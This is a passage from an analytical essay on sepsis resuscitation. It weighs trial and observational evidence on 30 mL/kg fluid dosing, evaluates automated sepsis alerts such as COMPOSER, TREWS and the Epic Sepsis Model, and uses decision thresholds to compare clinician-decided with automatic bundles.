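The largest American trial of the question is CLOVERS, reported in *Early Restrictive or Liberal Fluid Management for Sepsis-Induced Hypotension* (Shapiro, Douglas and colleagues, 2023). At 60 centres, 1,563 patients whose blood pressure was still low after at least a litre of fluid were randomly assigned to one of two treatments. One group got vasopressors early and little further fluid, a median of 1,267 mL over the next 24 hours. The other got fluid first, a median of 3,400 mL. By day 90, 14.0% of the first group had died before going home, compared with 14.9% of the second. The confidence interval for the difference ran from 4.4 percentage points fewer deaths with less fluid to 2.6 points more.

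Every patient in CLOVERS received fluid, though. They had already received a median of 2,050 mL when they entered the trial, and by the end of the first day even the restricted group had reached 3,300 mL, well above the bundle's dose for an 82 kg patient. The trial is therefore much better evidence about what to do after the first two litres than about whether to give them.

CLASSIC, a European trial, enrolled patients later in the illness, when they were already in intensive care with septic shock and had received at least one litre of fluid. McMullan and Silversides report 90-day death rates of 42.3% with restricted fluid and 42.1% with standard care.

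ARISE FLUIDS came closest to testing the decision that SEP-1 regulates. Peake, Macdonald and colleagues (2026) ran the trial at 51 sites in Australia, New Zealand and Ireland, with patients who had already received between one and two litres of fluid. The fluids group was to reach 30 mL/kg within three hours of arrival unless there was a reason not to. The vasopressor group stopped routine fluid and started vasopressors at once, with small extra infusions of fluid if needed. Over the first six hours, the fluids group received a median of 1,500 mL and the vasopressor group 500 mL. Both groups had received about 1,500 mL beforehand, so the trial compared totals of roughly three litres and two litres, or 37 mL/kg and 24 mL/kg for an 82 kg patient.

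A clinician commenting on the McMaster Optimal Aging Portal objected that the fluids group did not get the American dose. The objection is fair about timing but less convincing about volume. Half the patients entered the trial more than two hours after arrival, so some of the fluid must have come after the third hour.

The median patient in both groups spent 76 of the next 90 days alive and out of hospital. Pulmonary oedema was the only complication that clearly differed, affecting 24 of 482 patients (5.0%) in the fluids group and 3 of 481 (0.6%) in the vasopressor group. The treating doctors knew which treatment each patient had received and may have looked harder for oedema in those given more fluid, so Critical Care Reviews' *ARISE FLUIDS* treats the difference as plausible rather than proven. By day 28, more patients had died in the vasopressor group (12.9%) than in the fluids group (10.0%),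 a relative risk of 1.29 with an interval of 0.91 to 1.85. This difference may well be due to chance, but it does not support a general rule of giving less fluid.

Pooled results from earlier trials also show no clear difference in deaths. TheNNT's *Fluid Volumes in Adults with Sepsis*, which summarises a review of 13 trials with 4,006 adults, gives a relative risk of death of 0.98 with less fluid (interval 0.9 to 1.1). In five of the trials, there was no real difference in the volume each group received, but excluding those trials did not change the result.

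### The trials that found harm

In two African trials, however, death rates were higher in the groups given more fluid. McMullan and Silversides describe FEAST, which enrolled over 3,000 children with severe fever and poor circulation who were struggling to breathe or losing consciousness. Within 48 hours, 10.5% of those given rapid saline and 10.6% of those given rapid albumin, a protein solution, had died, compared with 7.3% of those given no rapid infusion. In Zambia, Andrews and colleagues (2017) tested an aggressive protocol in adults with sepsis and low blood pressure. Patients on the protocol received a median of 3.5 litres in six hours, compared with 2 litres for those on usual care, and 48.1% of them died, compared with 33% on usual care.

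| Trial | Patients | Fluid required before entry | Deaths with less fluid | Deaths with more fluid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLOVERS | 1,563 US adults | At least 1 litre | 14.0% | 14.9% |
| CLASSIC | 1,545 adults in European intensive care | At least 1 litre | 42.3% | 42.1% |
| ARISE FLUIDS (day 90) | 963 adults, nearly all Australasian | At least 1 litre | 16.4% | 14.4% |
| Andrews | 209 Zambian adults | None | 33% | 48.1% |
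| FEAST | Over 3,000 African children | None | 7.3% | 10.5% to 10.6% |

The three trials that found no difference all began after the first litre. The early fluid could therefore be what causes the harm, but the African trials differ from the others in too many ways to tell. FEAST studied children. The Zambian adults were in their mid-thirties on average, compared with about 60 in CLOVERS. Their protocol also included vasopressors and blood transfusions, so the fluid may not have caused the deaths. Shapiro and colleagues doubt that results from hospitals with few resources apply to hospitals with many.

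The usual form of that argument is that an American emergency room can put a patient with fluid in the lungs on a ventilator. This does not fully account for FEAST's results, because the extra deaths in that trial came from circulatory collapse, not fluid in the lungs. The African trials show that a large early infusion can do harm.

Most of these trials compared one planned fluid volume with another, but ANDROMEDA-SHOCK-2 (2025) tested a personalised protocol. Staff adjusted treatment to each patient's response, aiming to normalise capillary refill time, which is how long colour takes to return to a fingertip after someone presses it. According to McMullan and Silversides, these patients received less fluid than those given usual care and did better on a combined measure of death, time on life support and time in hospital. That measure can improve without any fall in deaths, so the result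 does not prove that the method saves lives. Still, patients received less fluid when staff adjusted treatment to their response, which a dose set by body weight does not allow.

### Patients whom the averages hide

The trials provide little evidence about patients like the woman on dialysis in Adam Hart's account, because clinicians had usually excluded such patients before randomisation. Peake and colleagues identified 2,080 eligible patients and enrolled 1,000. Morgenstern (2026), in *ARISE FLUIDS*, an appraisal for emergency physicians, notes that the main reasons for exclusion were a clear need for fluid, or heart or kidney failure that limited how much fluid a patient could take. CLOVERS excluded anyone with signs of fluid overload, required the treating clinician's consent, and let the clinical team override the protocol at any time. So the finding that volume makes no difference applies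 to patients for whom an experienced doctor could have chosen either more or less fluid. SEP-1 applies its dose to other patients too, unless someone documents an exception.

CLOVERS did enroll some patients with kidney disease, and Jorda, Douglas and colleagues (2024) studied this group in *Fluid management for sepsis-induced hypotension in patients with advanced chronic kidney disease*.

| CLOVERS patients | Deaths with less fluid | Deaths with more fluid |
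|---|---|---|
| On dialysis | 9 of 44 (20.5%) | 21 of 45 (46.7%) |
| Advanced kidney disease, no dialysis | 11 of 48 (22.9%) | 20 of 59 (33.9%) |
| Everyone else | 89 of 690 (12.9%) | 75 of 677 (11.1%) |
| All | 109 of 782 (14.0%) | 116 of 781 (14.9%) |

With less fluid, there were 21 fewer deaths among patients with advanced kidney disease and 14 more among everyone else, so the two differences nearly cancel out in the bottom row. If both are real, more fluid harms patients with advanced kidney disease and slightly helps everyone else, which the trial's average does not show.

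The apparent benefit of less fluid in kidney patients may not be real. Jorda and colleagues chose this subgroup after the trial had ended, and searching enough subgroups will turn up a striking result by chance. The groups were also uneven, since 16 of the 104 kidney patients given more fluid had cancer that had spread, compared with 4 of the 92 given less. The benefit remained after adjusting for that difference, but the researchers say the result should not guide treatment. In the original trial's planned analysis of dialysis patients, mortality was an estimated 20.2 percentage points lower with less fluid, with an interval from 41.9 points lower to 1.5 higher. For chronic heart failure, the estimate was 3.4 points lower, with an interval from 15.3 lower to 8.5 higher, so the data are compatible with either a large benefit or a substantial harm.

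Even taken at face value, the kidney result concerns fluid given later. These patients had received about 1,850 mL on average before the two groups' treatment differed.

### Why hospital records disagree

Without a trial in the patients who matter most here, researchers have turned to hospital records, and the records point in both directions.

Kuttab and colleagues studied 1,032 patients with severe sepsis or septic shock. According to *Fluid resuscitation and outcomes in heart failure patients with severe sepsis* (Acharya, Patel and colleagues, 2021), those who did not get 30 mL/kg of fluid within three hours were more likely to die in hospital, and having heart failure did not add to the risk. Acharya's own study covered 312 heart failure patients at a hospital in Fayetteville, North Carolina. After adjustment, each additional 250 mL in the first six hours was associated with 5% lower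 odds of death (odds ratio 0.95, interval 0.90 to 0.99), and the fluid did not raise the odds of needing a ventilator.

*Evidence-based fluid resuscitation of the septic HFpEF patient* (Ward, Acharya and Loschner, 2026) reviews the rest of the heart failure studies. Vaeli Zadeh and colleagues pooled four studies and found higher mortality with less than 30 mL/kg. Khan and colleagues found no difference in ventilator use among patients with heart failure, cirrhosis or kidney failure. But in Beagle and colleagues' study of heart failure patients with no sign of fluid overload on arrival, death or discharge to hospice rose almost linearly with the volume given. In Weng and Xu's study of patients with acutely worsening heart failure, survival was best at 10 to 15 mL/kg in the first three hours, and more patients needed a breathing tube above 20 mL/kg.

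A meta-analysis of five retrospective studies, summarised in Tran (2022), *30 ml/kg in sepsis*, does not settle whether the full dose harms patients prone to fluid overload. The studies included 5,804 patients with heart failure or end-stage kidney disease. The odds ratio for death within 30 days was 1.42 with the full dose, with a confidence interval from 0.88 to 2.3. Tran calls the outcomes similar, but that is too favourable to the full dose, because the data are compatible with anything from a small benefit to more than double the odds of death. Only 544 of the patients (9%) had received the full dose, which suggests that clinicians seldom follow the rule in this group.

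That reluctance also makes the comparisons hard to trust, because doctors do not pick the volume at random. They give less fluid to patients with failing hearts, who are more likely to die whatever they get, and this makes small volumes look dangerous. They give more to the patients with the lowest blood pressure, so large volumes look dangerous too. And a patient who dies in the second hour never receives the full dose, so the death counts against the smaller volume.

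Acharya's cohort shows how much then rests on the adjustment. The heart failure patients who got the full dose received about 2,100 mL more than those who did not, or some 8.4 steps of 250 mL. At an odds ratio of 0.95 per step:

0.95^8.4 ≈ 0.65

The model implies that the full dose cut the odds of death by about a third. In the raw figures, 33% of patients who got the full dose died, compared with 30% of those who did not get it. The full-dose patients started with lower blood pressure and faster pulses, so some adjustment is justified. But the model also adjusted for vasopressors, which doctors may start because they have decided to hold back fluid. Adjusting for them can distort the estimate in either direction.

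Ali, Kordi and colleagues (2026) pooled randomised trials and observational studies separately in *Restrictive Versus Liberal Fluid Strategy for Initial Resuscitation in Sepsis*. The relative risk of death with restricted rather than liberal fluid was 0.99 in the nine randomised trials and 0.69 in the observational studies. A bias that can produce an apparent 31% benefit where the trials find none could as easily produce the benefits and harms reported in the heart failure literature.

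### Patients who turn out not to have sepsis

The patients discussed so far had sepsis, or their doctors thought they did. A protocol has to act earlier, on the signs available in the first hours, and many patients with those signs have a different condition.

Eight years of emergency records at one academic hospital included 3,121 adults who met the current criteria for sepsis within six hours of arrival. By discharge, only 25% had an explicit diagnosis of sepsis, or 48% when diagnoses that merely imply sepsis were also counted. Among the 1,032 who also had low blood pressure and raised lactate, the group most likely to qualify for the fluid dose, the figures were 48% and 62%. Discharge codes miss some real cases, so the true shares with sepsis are probably higher, but 38% of this sickest group had neither an explicit nor an implied diagnosis.

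Of the patients who met the criteria but left without a sepsis diagnosis, between 19% and 36% had at least one risk factor for harm from a large volume of fluid. If those shares also hold in the sickest group, 38 to 52 of every 100 patients in that group do not have sepsis, and 7 to 19 both lack sepsis and have a reason to avoid the dose. Most of those 7 to 19 might still receive 2,460 mL without harm. Some patients without sepsis need the fluid, because dehydration also lowers blood pressure. The worst case is a patient whose blood pressure is low because of heart failure. That patient meets the bundle's trigger but has no infection for antibiotics to treat, and the fluid makes the heart failure worse.

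### The harm of giving too little

Withholding fluid can also harm patients. Vasopressors raise blood pressure by narrowing the vessels, and in a patient who is short of volume they can restore blood pressure while the organs still get too little blood. The trials don't show that withholding fluid is safe for such patients, since CLOVERS excluded people severely depleted for reasons other than sepsis and many of those left out of ARISE FLUIDS clearly needed fluid. Ward and colleagues cite a study by Leisman and colleagues in which patients whose fluid started within two hours survived more often, including those with heart failure. Selection may explain part of that, as it may with Kuttab's result, but telling emergency staff to delay fluid would be rash.

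Relying on vasopressors can also require more intensive care beds, which a full hospital may not have. In ARISE FLUIDS, 76.5% of the vasopressor group went to intensive care, compared with 67.8% of the fluids group.

For the typical adult with septic shock, the trials show little difference in outcome between two litres and three, apart from a probable rise in pulmonary oedema with the larger volume. The full dose plausibly kills some patients with kidney or heart failure. The physiology predicts this and the CLOVERS kidney data are consistent with it, but none of these trials tested the first 30 mL/kg in those patients, and the records cannot replace such a trial. The uncertainty is a reason to start with a smaller volume and examine the patient before giving more, but not to withhold treatment.

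## What happens to patients when an automated alert starts the bundle?

Hospitals use two kinds of automated sepsis alert to start treatment sooner. A rule-based screen checks a few signs and raises an alert when enough of them are abnormal. A learned model combines many measurements, using patterns from past patients' records.

### Learned models: COMPOSER and TREWS

*Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) describes COMPOSER, a neural network that UC San Diego Health runs in two emergency departments. Once an hour, COMPOSER uses laboratory results, vital signs, age, sex, other illnesses and medication to estimate a patient's risk of developing sepsis within four hours. It does not classify patients who are too unlike those in its training data. If the score crosses the threshold, a nurse who opens the patient's chart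 sees an alert listing the main factors behind the score.

The nurse can answer that there is no sign of infection, that treatment or testing is already under way, or that she will notify a physician immediately. Choosing an answer does not order any treatment. Nurses chose to notify a physician about 55% of the time and closed only 5.9% of the alerts without answering. Each nurse received fewer than two alerts a month on average, few enough to take each one seriously.

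The researchers compared 5,065 sepsis patients from the 705 days before the alert launched in December 2022 with 1,152 from the 145 days after. Compliance with the hospital's sepsis bundle rose from 48.3% to 53.4%, and the share of eligible patients who got the full 30 mL/kg of fluid on time rose from 54.2% to 59.3%. After the launch, 9.5% of sepsis patients died in hospital. A statistical model projected that 11.4% would have died without the alert, a difference of 1.9 percentage points (confidence interval 0.3 to 3.5), or about 22 fewer deaths in five months.

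More than half of that difference comes from the projection. Mortality before the launch was 10.3%, so it actually fell by only 0.8 points. The projection was higher partly because it adjusted for the season, because sepsis patients tend to do worse in winter. The adjustment is reasonable, but the result depends on it.

Better compliance can explain little of the gain. Suppose compliance lowers a patient's risk of death by 5.7 percentage points, as in the most favourable large study of SEP-1. Making care compliant for another 5% of patients would then lower overall mortality by:

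0.05 × 5.7 ≈ 0.3 percentage points

Faster antibiotics may account for some of the rest, because patients treated after one hour and after nearly three both count as compliant. The alert may also have changed who counted as a sepsis patient. The researchers' definition required signs of organ failure, a blood culture and at least four days of antibiotics, and an alert can prompt staff to order the last two. The number of sepsis patients rose from 7.2 a day before the launch to 7.9 after it. If all the extra patients had mild illnesses and survived, mortality would have fallen from 10.3% to 9.3% even if the alert saved no one. The typical patient was equally ill in both periods, which is some evidence against this explanation, and a winter rise in infections could account for the extra cases.

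Deaths fell significantly at only one of the two hospitals, which serves many poor and uninsured patients. *Integrating artificial intelligence into healthcare systems* (Kwong, Nickel and colleagues, 2024), an editorial on the study, suggests that patients at the other hospital may have been too ill for earlier treatment to help. It adds that nurses may have followed the alerts more carefully because they knew researchers were watching.

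Johns Hopkins tested a model called the Targeted Real-Time Early Warning System (TREWS) at five hospitals. It estimates a patient's risk of septic shock from their history, current vital signs and laboratory results. Scientific American's *Algorithm That Detects Sepsis Cut Deaths by Nearly 20 Percent* describes the alert as a note in the corner of the patient's record, with a list of reasons. Doctors and nurses can keep working when it appears, and they are free to disagree with it. They evaluated 89% of the alerts. According to *Transforming sepsis management*, about 27% of the alerts are correct.

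*Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* reports that Adams and colleagues found mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when clinicians acted on a TREWS alert within three hours than when they did not. *Artificial intelligence in acute and critical care* adds that the median time to the first antibiotic order was 1.85 hours shorter. Every patient in the mortality comparison had an alert, so the comparison measures the value of a quick response rather than the alert itself. Clinicians probably respond fastest when sepsis is obvious, so the comparison has the same weakness as the studies of SEP-1 compliance. Suchi Saria, who led the work, founded the company that sells TREWS.

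Randomised trials of learned models have had mixed results. *The Japanese Clinical Practice Guidelines for Management of Sepsis and Septic Shock* describes an intensive care trial of a model called InSight, in which 9.0% of patients died with the model and 21.3% without it. According to Boussina and colleagues, the trial had 142 patients, so the difference amounts to about nine deaths. Scott and colleagues tested an alert for septic shock by switching it on at different sites in random order. *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions* reports that 39.0% of patients received early treatment with the alert and 38.9% without it. The alert also made no material difference to how soon patients got antibiotics or how many developed shock.

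### The Epic Sepsis Model

Epic's first sepsis model reached hundreds of US hospitals after its release in 2018. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had ordered antibiotics. A doctor who suspects sepsis may order them, which raises the score and can trigger an alert about a patient the doctor is already treating. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) warns that such information can make a model look accurate even though the information enters the record too late to help.

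In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) measured how much this mattered in 77,582 hospital stays at Michigan. They first counted all the model's scores, then only those from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. Finally, they excluded any score that came after the first blood culture, lactate test, antibiotic or fluid order. A model that ranked patients at random would have an area under the curve of 0.5.

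| Scores counted | Area under the curve | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Also before any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

Sepsis occurred in 4.9% of the stays, so a positive predictive value of 5% means that a patient flagged early was about as likely to have sepsis as the average patient. Some of the drop would affect any model, because an earlier cut-off leaves less data. Clinicians also order cultures and lactate tests when they do not strongly suspect sepsis. But in 84.8% of the sepsis cases, they placed one of these orders before the patient met the criteria, so they had often begun to act before the point at which researchers usually judge a model.

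A late alert that starts a fixed protocol can reverse a decision a doctor has already made, while one the doctor can dismiss is mostly a nuisance. For example, a doctor might examine a patient, give one litre of fluid and choose to stop there, then find a nurse hanging the second litre because the score has just crossed the threshold.

Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that an earlier study from Michigan found the model missed two-thirds of sepsis patients. Epic disputed the findings. The first version of the model did better in a small randomised project at a single hospital. ContagionLive's *Prospective Real-World Study Finds Epic Sepsis Model Speeds Antibiotics* reports that patients in the alert group got antibiotics sooner, and Boussina and colleagues note that they spent more of the next 28 days alive and out of hospital. A model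 that ranks patients poorly may still help if it prompts a busy team to act sooner on sepsis it already suspects.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. By August 2025, organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 organisations still used the first. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* compared the two versions at thresholds that caught 60% of sepsis cases. Depending on the health system, 13% to 26% of the new model's flags were correct, compared with 7% to 14% of the old model's. The threshold needed to catch 60% of cases ranged from 14 to 37, so a hospital cannot safely copy another's.

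The new model also relies much less on clinicians' own suspicions. It ranked patients only slightly less accurately when the researchers counted only scores from before a clinician's first antibiotic, lactate or culture order. Its correct alerts came a median of 1.4 to 7.1 hours before that order. These figures exclude patients who met the sepsis criteria in their first hour without a blood count, who made up 10% to 30% of the sepsis cases at each site.

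In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) tested the second version silently at three hospitals near Boston, without adapting it to local patients. When they counted each hospital stay once, they found six false alerts for every true one. But the model rescores patients every 15 minutes and can flag the same person repeatedly. When the researchers checked hourly whether sepsis followed within eight hours, they found 24 false alerts for every true one.

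Hospitals often silence repeat alerts to spare staff. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour silence after each alert, the model's area under the curve fell from 0.62 to 0.53, little better than chance. For some patients, an early false alert had silenced later alerts just as sepsis was developing. Neither evaluation of the second version tested whether it improved patient outcomes.

### Rule-based screens

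A randomised trial at a US teaching hospital tested a simple alert in 1,123 inpatients outside intensive care. When the software found signs of infection and organ failure, plus at least three general signs of inflammation, it paged a specially trained nurse and, for medical patients, the treating team. They were to go to the bedside and decide whether the patient had severe sepsis. If no doctor was available, the nurse could order blood cultures and a repeat lactate test under a standing protocol, but a doctor had to order everything else.

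The alert made little measurable difference in the trial. Within three hours, 35% of patients with a visible alert had new antibiotic orders, compared with 37% of those whose alert was hidden. The rates of death in hospital within 30 days were 6.2% and 6.8%, respectively. About two-thirds of the patients were already on antibiotics when the alert fired. The trial could have missed a modest benefit because the hospital ended it early to give everyone the alert, with little more than a third of the planned patients enrolled.

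This alert was right about 61% of the time, far more often than the learned models, yet physicians did not follow it with the full bundle. Of 26 who answered a survey about confirmed cases, only two had given the recommended 30 mL/kg of fluid. Most of the others said they worried about fluid overload. A hardwired protocol would have given many more patients the full dose, but the trial cannot show whether that would have helped or harmed them.

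*Electronic Sepsis Screening Among Patients Admitted to Hospital Wards* (Arabi, Alsaawi and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest randomised test of a sepsis alert, the SCREEN trial, at five hospitals in Saudi Arabia. Under a rule called qSOFA, the alert was triggered by only two of three signs within 12 hours: fast breathing, low blood pressure or an altered mental state. It went to both the nurse and the physician, who, according to NEJM Journal Watch, were expected to acknowledge it, document their response and consider treatment.

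In SCREEN, the wards all began with silent alerts and switched to visible ones in random order (a stepped-wedge design). Among 60,055 patients, 3.2% died in hospital within 90 days with visible alerts and 3.1% with silent ones, according to Critical Care Reviews. But after adjustment, the relative risk of death was 0.85 with visible alerts (confidence interval 0.77 to 0.93).

The two results differ because of timing. In a stepped-wedge trial, most patients with visible alerts arrive later than most patients without them, and here the later months fell in the COVID-19 pandemic. On admission, 11.8% of patients in the visible-alert group had COVID-19, compared with 5.2% in the silent group. Comparing wards within the same period is the right way to correct for this, and the random order of rollout makes SCREEN stronger evidence than a before-and-after study. But the benefit appears only after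 adjustment, so it depends on how well the analysis accounted for a pandemic that also disrupted the trial.

Observational studies look more favourable. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* combined 22 studies, only one of them a randomised trial, with 19,580 patients in total. Kshatri (2026), in *From AUC to Action*, reports the pooled relative risk of death as 0.81 with an alert system, and urges hospitals to check that alerts do not increase overtreatment. Alerts can bring milder cases into a hospital's sepsis count, as may have happened in San Diego, so I would put more weight on SCREEN than on this figure.

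### Extra treatment and lost time

SCREEN also provides the best measurements of side effects. In the table, the first three rows cover only patients who triggered an alert, visible or silent, and the remaining rows cover nearly everyone on the wards. Kidney replacement therapy mostly means dialysis, and a code blue is an emergency call, usually for a cardiac arrest.

| What happened | Visible alerts | Silent alerts | Adjusted odds ratio (95% interval) |
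|---|---|---|---|
| Lactate test within 12 hours | 14.2% | 10.3% | |
| Intravenous fluids within 12 hours | 14.4% | 6.8% | |
| New antibiotics during the ward stay | 80.8% | 72.2% | |
| New kidney replacement therapy | 4.5% | 3.6% | 1.20 (1.11 to 1.31) |
| New *C. difficile* infection | 0.6% | 0.5% | 1.30 (1.03 to 1.65) |
| Code blue | 1.0% | 0.6% | 1.24 (1.02 to 1.50) |

Fluid use after an alert doubled, and more patients needed kidney replacement therapy. The extra fluid could have contributed, but COVID-19 can also damage the kidneys, so the trial does not establish a cause. *C. difficile* also rose, probably because more flagged patients got antibiotics. But new infections with drug-resistant bacteria fell slightly, and the average number of days without antibiotics barely changed.

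Boussina and colleagues did not study how COMPOSER's alerts affected patients without sepsis. The model produced about 235 alerts a month, or roughly 1,100 during the study. If 20% were correct, as in earlier tests, there were about 900 false alerts, or about 40 for each of the 22 lives the researchers think were saved. The trade-off is much worse if each false alert leads to two litres of fluid and a course of antibiotics than if it only takes up a nurse's time.

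Alerts also take staff time away from other patients, and the effect of this is harder to measure. SCREEN counted deaths among all patients on its wards, so its result would include any deaths that occurred because a nurse was answering another patient's alert. The San Diego study counted only sepsis patients, so it could not detect harm to anyone else.

Staff with little time may stop reading what comes with an alert. *Lessons learned from sepsis microlearning intervention* describes a trial in which researchers attached a short lesson on sepsis care to an alert that fired more than 30,000 times. Nurses opened the lesson 30 times, and patients did not receive antibiotics any sooner.

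### Does the benefit depend on someone deciding?

None of these studies directly compared advisory coupling with hardwired coupling. A trial that did would use the same model and threshold on every ward, and randomly assign wards either to let a clinician decide on each flag or to start the bundle automatically. Hospitals have often introduced an alert together with other changes, so their separate effects are hard to identify. *Digital Alerting and Outcomes in Patients With Sepsis*, a review of 16 studies, found that four had added an electronic order set and several had added a rapid response team. *The impact of a multifaceted intervention including sepsis electronic alert system* describes a Saudi emergency department that introduced an alert and an order set together and texted physicians each week about their bundle compliance.

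Daniel Leisman and colleagues tested automated reminders to finish the bundle in *Effect of Automated Real-Time Feedback on Early-Sepsis Care* (2023). In alternating weeks, software paged clinicians when a bundle step was still missing within an hour of its deadline. The trial included 1,377 patients, according to *Can Real Time Alerts Improve Guideline Adherence in Sepsis Care* in Physician's Weekly. Patients entered the trial only after a clinician had confirmed that sepsis was likely, so the software enforced a decision a person had already made. Even with that check, many of the patients had negative cultures and stopped antibiotics early.

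A newer trial, reported by Clinical Trials Arena, tried to raise SEP-1 compliance by giving physicians feedback from a language model made by Clariyon. The trial involved 66 physicians treating 301 patients.

Good results from an alert that clinicians read do not show that it would be safe to remove their decision. Suppose a model flags 100 patients, of whom 20 have sepsis. Clinicians start the bundle for 18 of those 20 and, by mistake, for 20 of the other 80. Let b be the average benefit of the bundle to a patient with sepsis and h its average harm to a patient without it. The total effect is:

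With clinicians deciding: 18b − 20h

With the bundle automatic: 20b − 80h

The advisory alert does more good than harm if b is more than about 1.1 times h. Automating the bundle means treating two more patients with sepsis and 60 more without sepsis, so it improves on the advisory alert only if b is more than 30 times h. If b is less than 4 times h, the automatic bundle does more harm than good. For example, if b is twice h, a trial of the advisory alert would find a benefit, but a hospital that then automated the bundle would harm its patients overall.

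The answer changes if clinicians are worse at recognising sepsis. If they treated only 10 of the 20 patients who had it, automation would be better once b was more than 6 times h. The San Diego study suggests that such misses matter. The researchers estimated that a typical 80-year-old man with sepsis would get antibiotics 14.5 hours after arrival if his nurse had answered that there was no sign of infection, and 7.7 hours after arrival if she had notified a physician. Some of that gap probably reflects how hard the cases were to recognise, but the nurses' answers may also have delayed treatment.

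Several trials should show more about how to deliver alerts, though they are not designed to settle this question. Columbia University's *Sepsis Electronic Prompting for Timely Intervention and Care for Emergency Department Patients* tests alerts to nurses, to prescribing clinicians and to both. Its companion trial, ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Sepsis Electronic Prompting for Timely Intervention and Care for Inpatients*, has 12,284 patients and excludes those whose treatment has already begun, which avoids the late alerts that were a problem with Epic's first model. In ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Assessment for Implementation Methods in Sepsis*, the alert starts the clock for a one-hour bundle. Tundra Space's *CCAT Hospital-Onset Sepsis Systematic Detection and Structured Interventions* describes a 3,700-patient trial, scheduled to begin in October 2026, that links a commercial sepsis score to a critical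 care team. The bedside nurse who receives the alert can decline.

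## What is lost when one flag sets off one set of actions?

The steps in the sepsis bundle differ in how much they can help or harm. Drawing blood for a lactate test harms almost nobody, while two litres of fluid can flood the lungs of a patient with failing kidneys. A doctor can reasonably order the blood test on a faint suspicion of sepsis and want much better evidence before giving the fluid, but a hardwired flag applies the same cut-off to both.

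### How likely must the disease be?

Pauker and Kassirer (1980), in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, worked out how to set such cut-offs. Let p be the probability that the patient has the disease. B is the net benefit of acting if the disease is present, meaning how much better off the patient is with the treatment than without it, side effects included. H is the harm of acting if the disease is absent. On average, acting gains p × B and loses (1 − p) × H, so it is worthwhile when:

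p × B > (1 − p) × H

Adding p × H to both sides gives p × (H + B) > H, and therefore:

p > H / (H + B)

If the benefit of treatment is nine times the harm, the threshold is 10%. If the two are equal, it is 50%, and if the benefit is zero, it is 100%. If the treatment hurts even patients who have the disease, no probability is high enough to justify it. That may have been true for the woman on dialysis in Adam Hart's account.

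The threshold also depends on what the patient cares about. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) adds a weight for how much a patient minds the harms of treatment compared with those of the disease. In this model, doubling the weight doubles the threshold.

The formula assumes that the model predicts whether a patient already has a disease. Some models, including TREWS, instead predict an outcome that treatment is supposed to prevent, such as septic shock. For these models, Djulbegovic and colleagues derive a threshold equal to the harm of the treatment divided by the share of bad outcomes it prevents. Suppose a treatment prevents a quarter of shock cases, and its side effects are as bad as a 2-percentage-point rise in the risk of shock. The treatment is then worth giving to patients whose risk is above 0.02 / 0.25 = 8%. A hospital that replaces one kind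 of model with the other must recalculate its threshold.

Pauker and Kassirer also derived two thresholds for deciding what to do when a test is available. The doctor should leave the patient untreated below the lower threshold, treat at once above the upper one, and test first between them. A flag that leads straight to treatment leaves out the option of testing first.

### One bundle, two kinds of patient

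The units of benefit and harm in the following example are invented. A model flags 100 patients, each with a 40% chance of sepsis, and 15 have failing kidneys.

| Step and patients | B | H | Threshold | Best choice at 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluid for the 85 with working kidneys | 6 | 1 | 14% | Give |
| Fluid for the 15 with failing kidneys | 2 | 6 | 75% | Withhold |
| Antibiotics for the same 15 | 5 | 1 | 17% | Give |

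The total effect of giving everyone the fluid is:

Working kidneys: 85 × (0.4 × 6 − 0.6 × 1) = 153

Failing kidneys: 15 × (0.4 × 2 − 0.6 × 6) = −42

Total: 153 − 42 = 111

Clinicians who withheld fluid from exactly the right 15 patients would achieve 153 units, 42 more than the rigid rule. Real clinicians will also withhold it from some patients who need it, and each such mistake loses 1.8 units. If they wrongly exempt more than about 23 of the 85 patients who need fluid, or 27%, the rigid rule does better. If they spot only 10 of the 15 kidney patients, they gain only 28 units over the rigid rule before any such mistakes, and the limit falls to about 18% of the 85. Judging whether clinicians are that accurate requires evidence about their decisions.

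The result also depends heavily on how often flagged patients have sepsis. A 40% chance is generous, since Tuttle and colleagues found that only 14.5% of the hospital stays flagged by Epic's second model involved sepsis. At 14.5%, the benefit of fluid barely offsets its harm for the 85 patients with working kidneys, and fluid does great harm to the other 15. Giving it to everyone would then produce a net loss of 71 units.

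Antibiotics are still a good choice for the kidney patients, for whom they are worth:

15 × (0.4 × 5 − 0.6 × 1) = 21

If the bundle is all or nothing, these patients cannot get the antibiotics without the fluid. Assuming their effects add up, the two treatments together have a B of 7 and an H of 7, so the threshold is 50%. At a 40% chance of sepsis, withholding both is better than giving both, but it gives up 21 units from the antibiotics. An exception for only the fluid avoids its harm and keeps the benefit of the antibiotics, so exceptions should apply to single steps and not to the whole bundle.

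A fixed dose raises the same difficulty as a fixed cut-off. McMullan and Silversides trace the 30 mL/kg dose to the average volume that patients in clinical trials had received before randomisation. Individual patients had received more or less than this, presumably in part because their doctors thought they needed it. The bundle made that average the dose for everybody, although McMullan and Silversides think some groups probably do better with less fluid and others with more.

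### What the record does not contain

A model's 40% estimate of sepsis risk is an average over patients whose records look alike. Suppose a doctor examines two of these patients, finds an infected wound on one, and learns that the other has been vomiting for three days. The first patient's chance of sepsis might be 70% and the second's 10%. The second patient's risk is then below the example's 14% threshold for giving fluid, though dehydration may be a good reason to give it anyway.

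A better sepsis model only improves the diagnosis, and a bedside fact about how the treatment will affect the patient can matter far more. With the example's values, giving fluid to a patient with working kidneys and a 10% chance of sepsis loses 0.3 units on average, while giving it to a kidney patient with a 40% chance loses 2.8.

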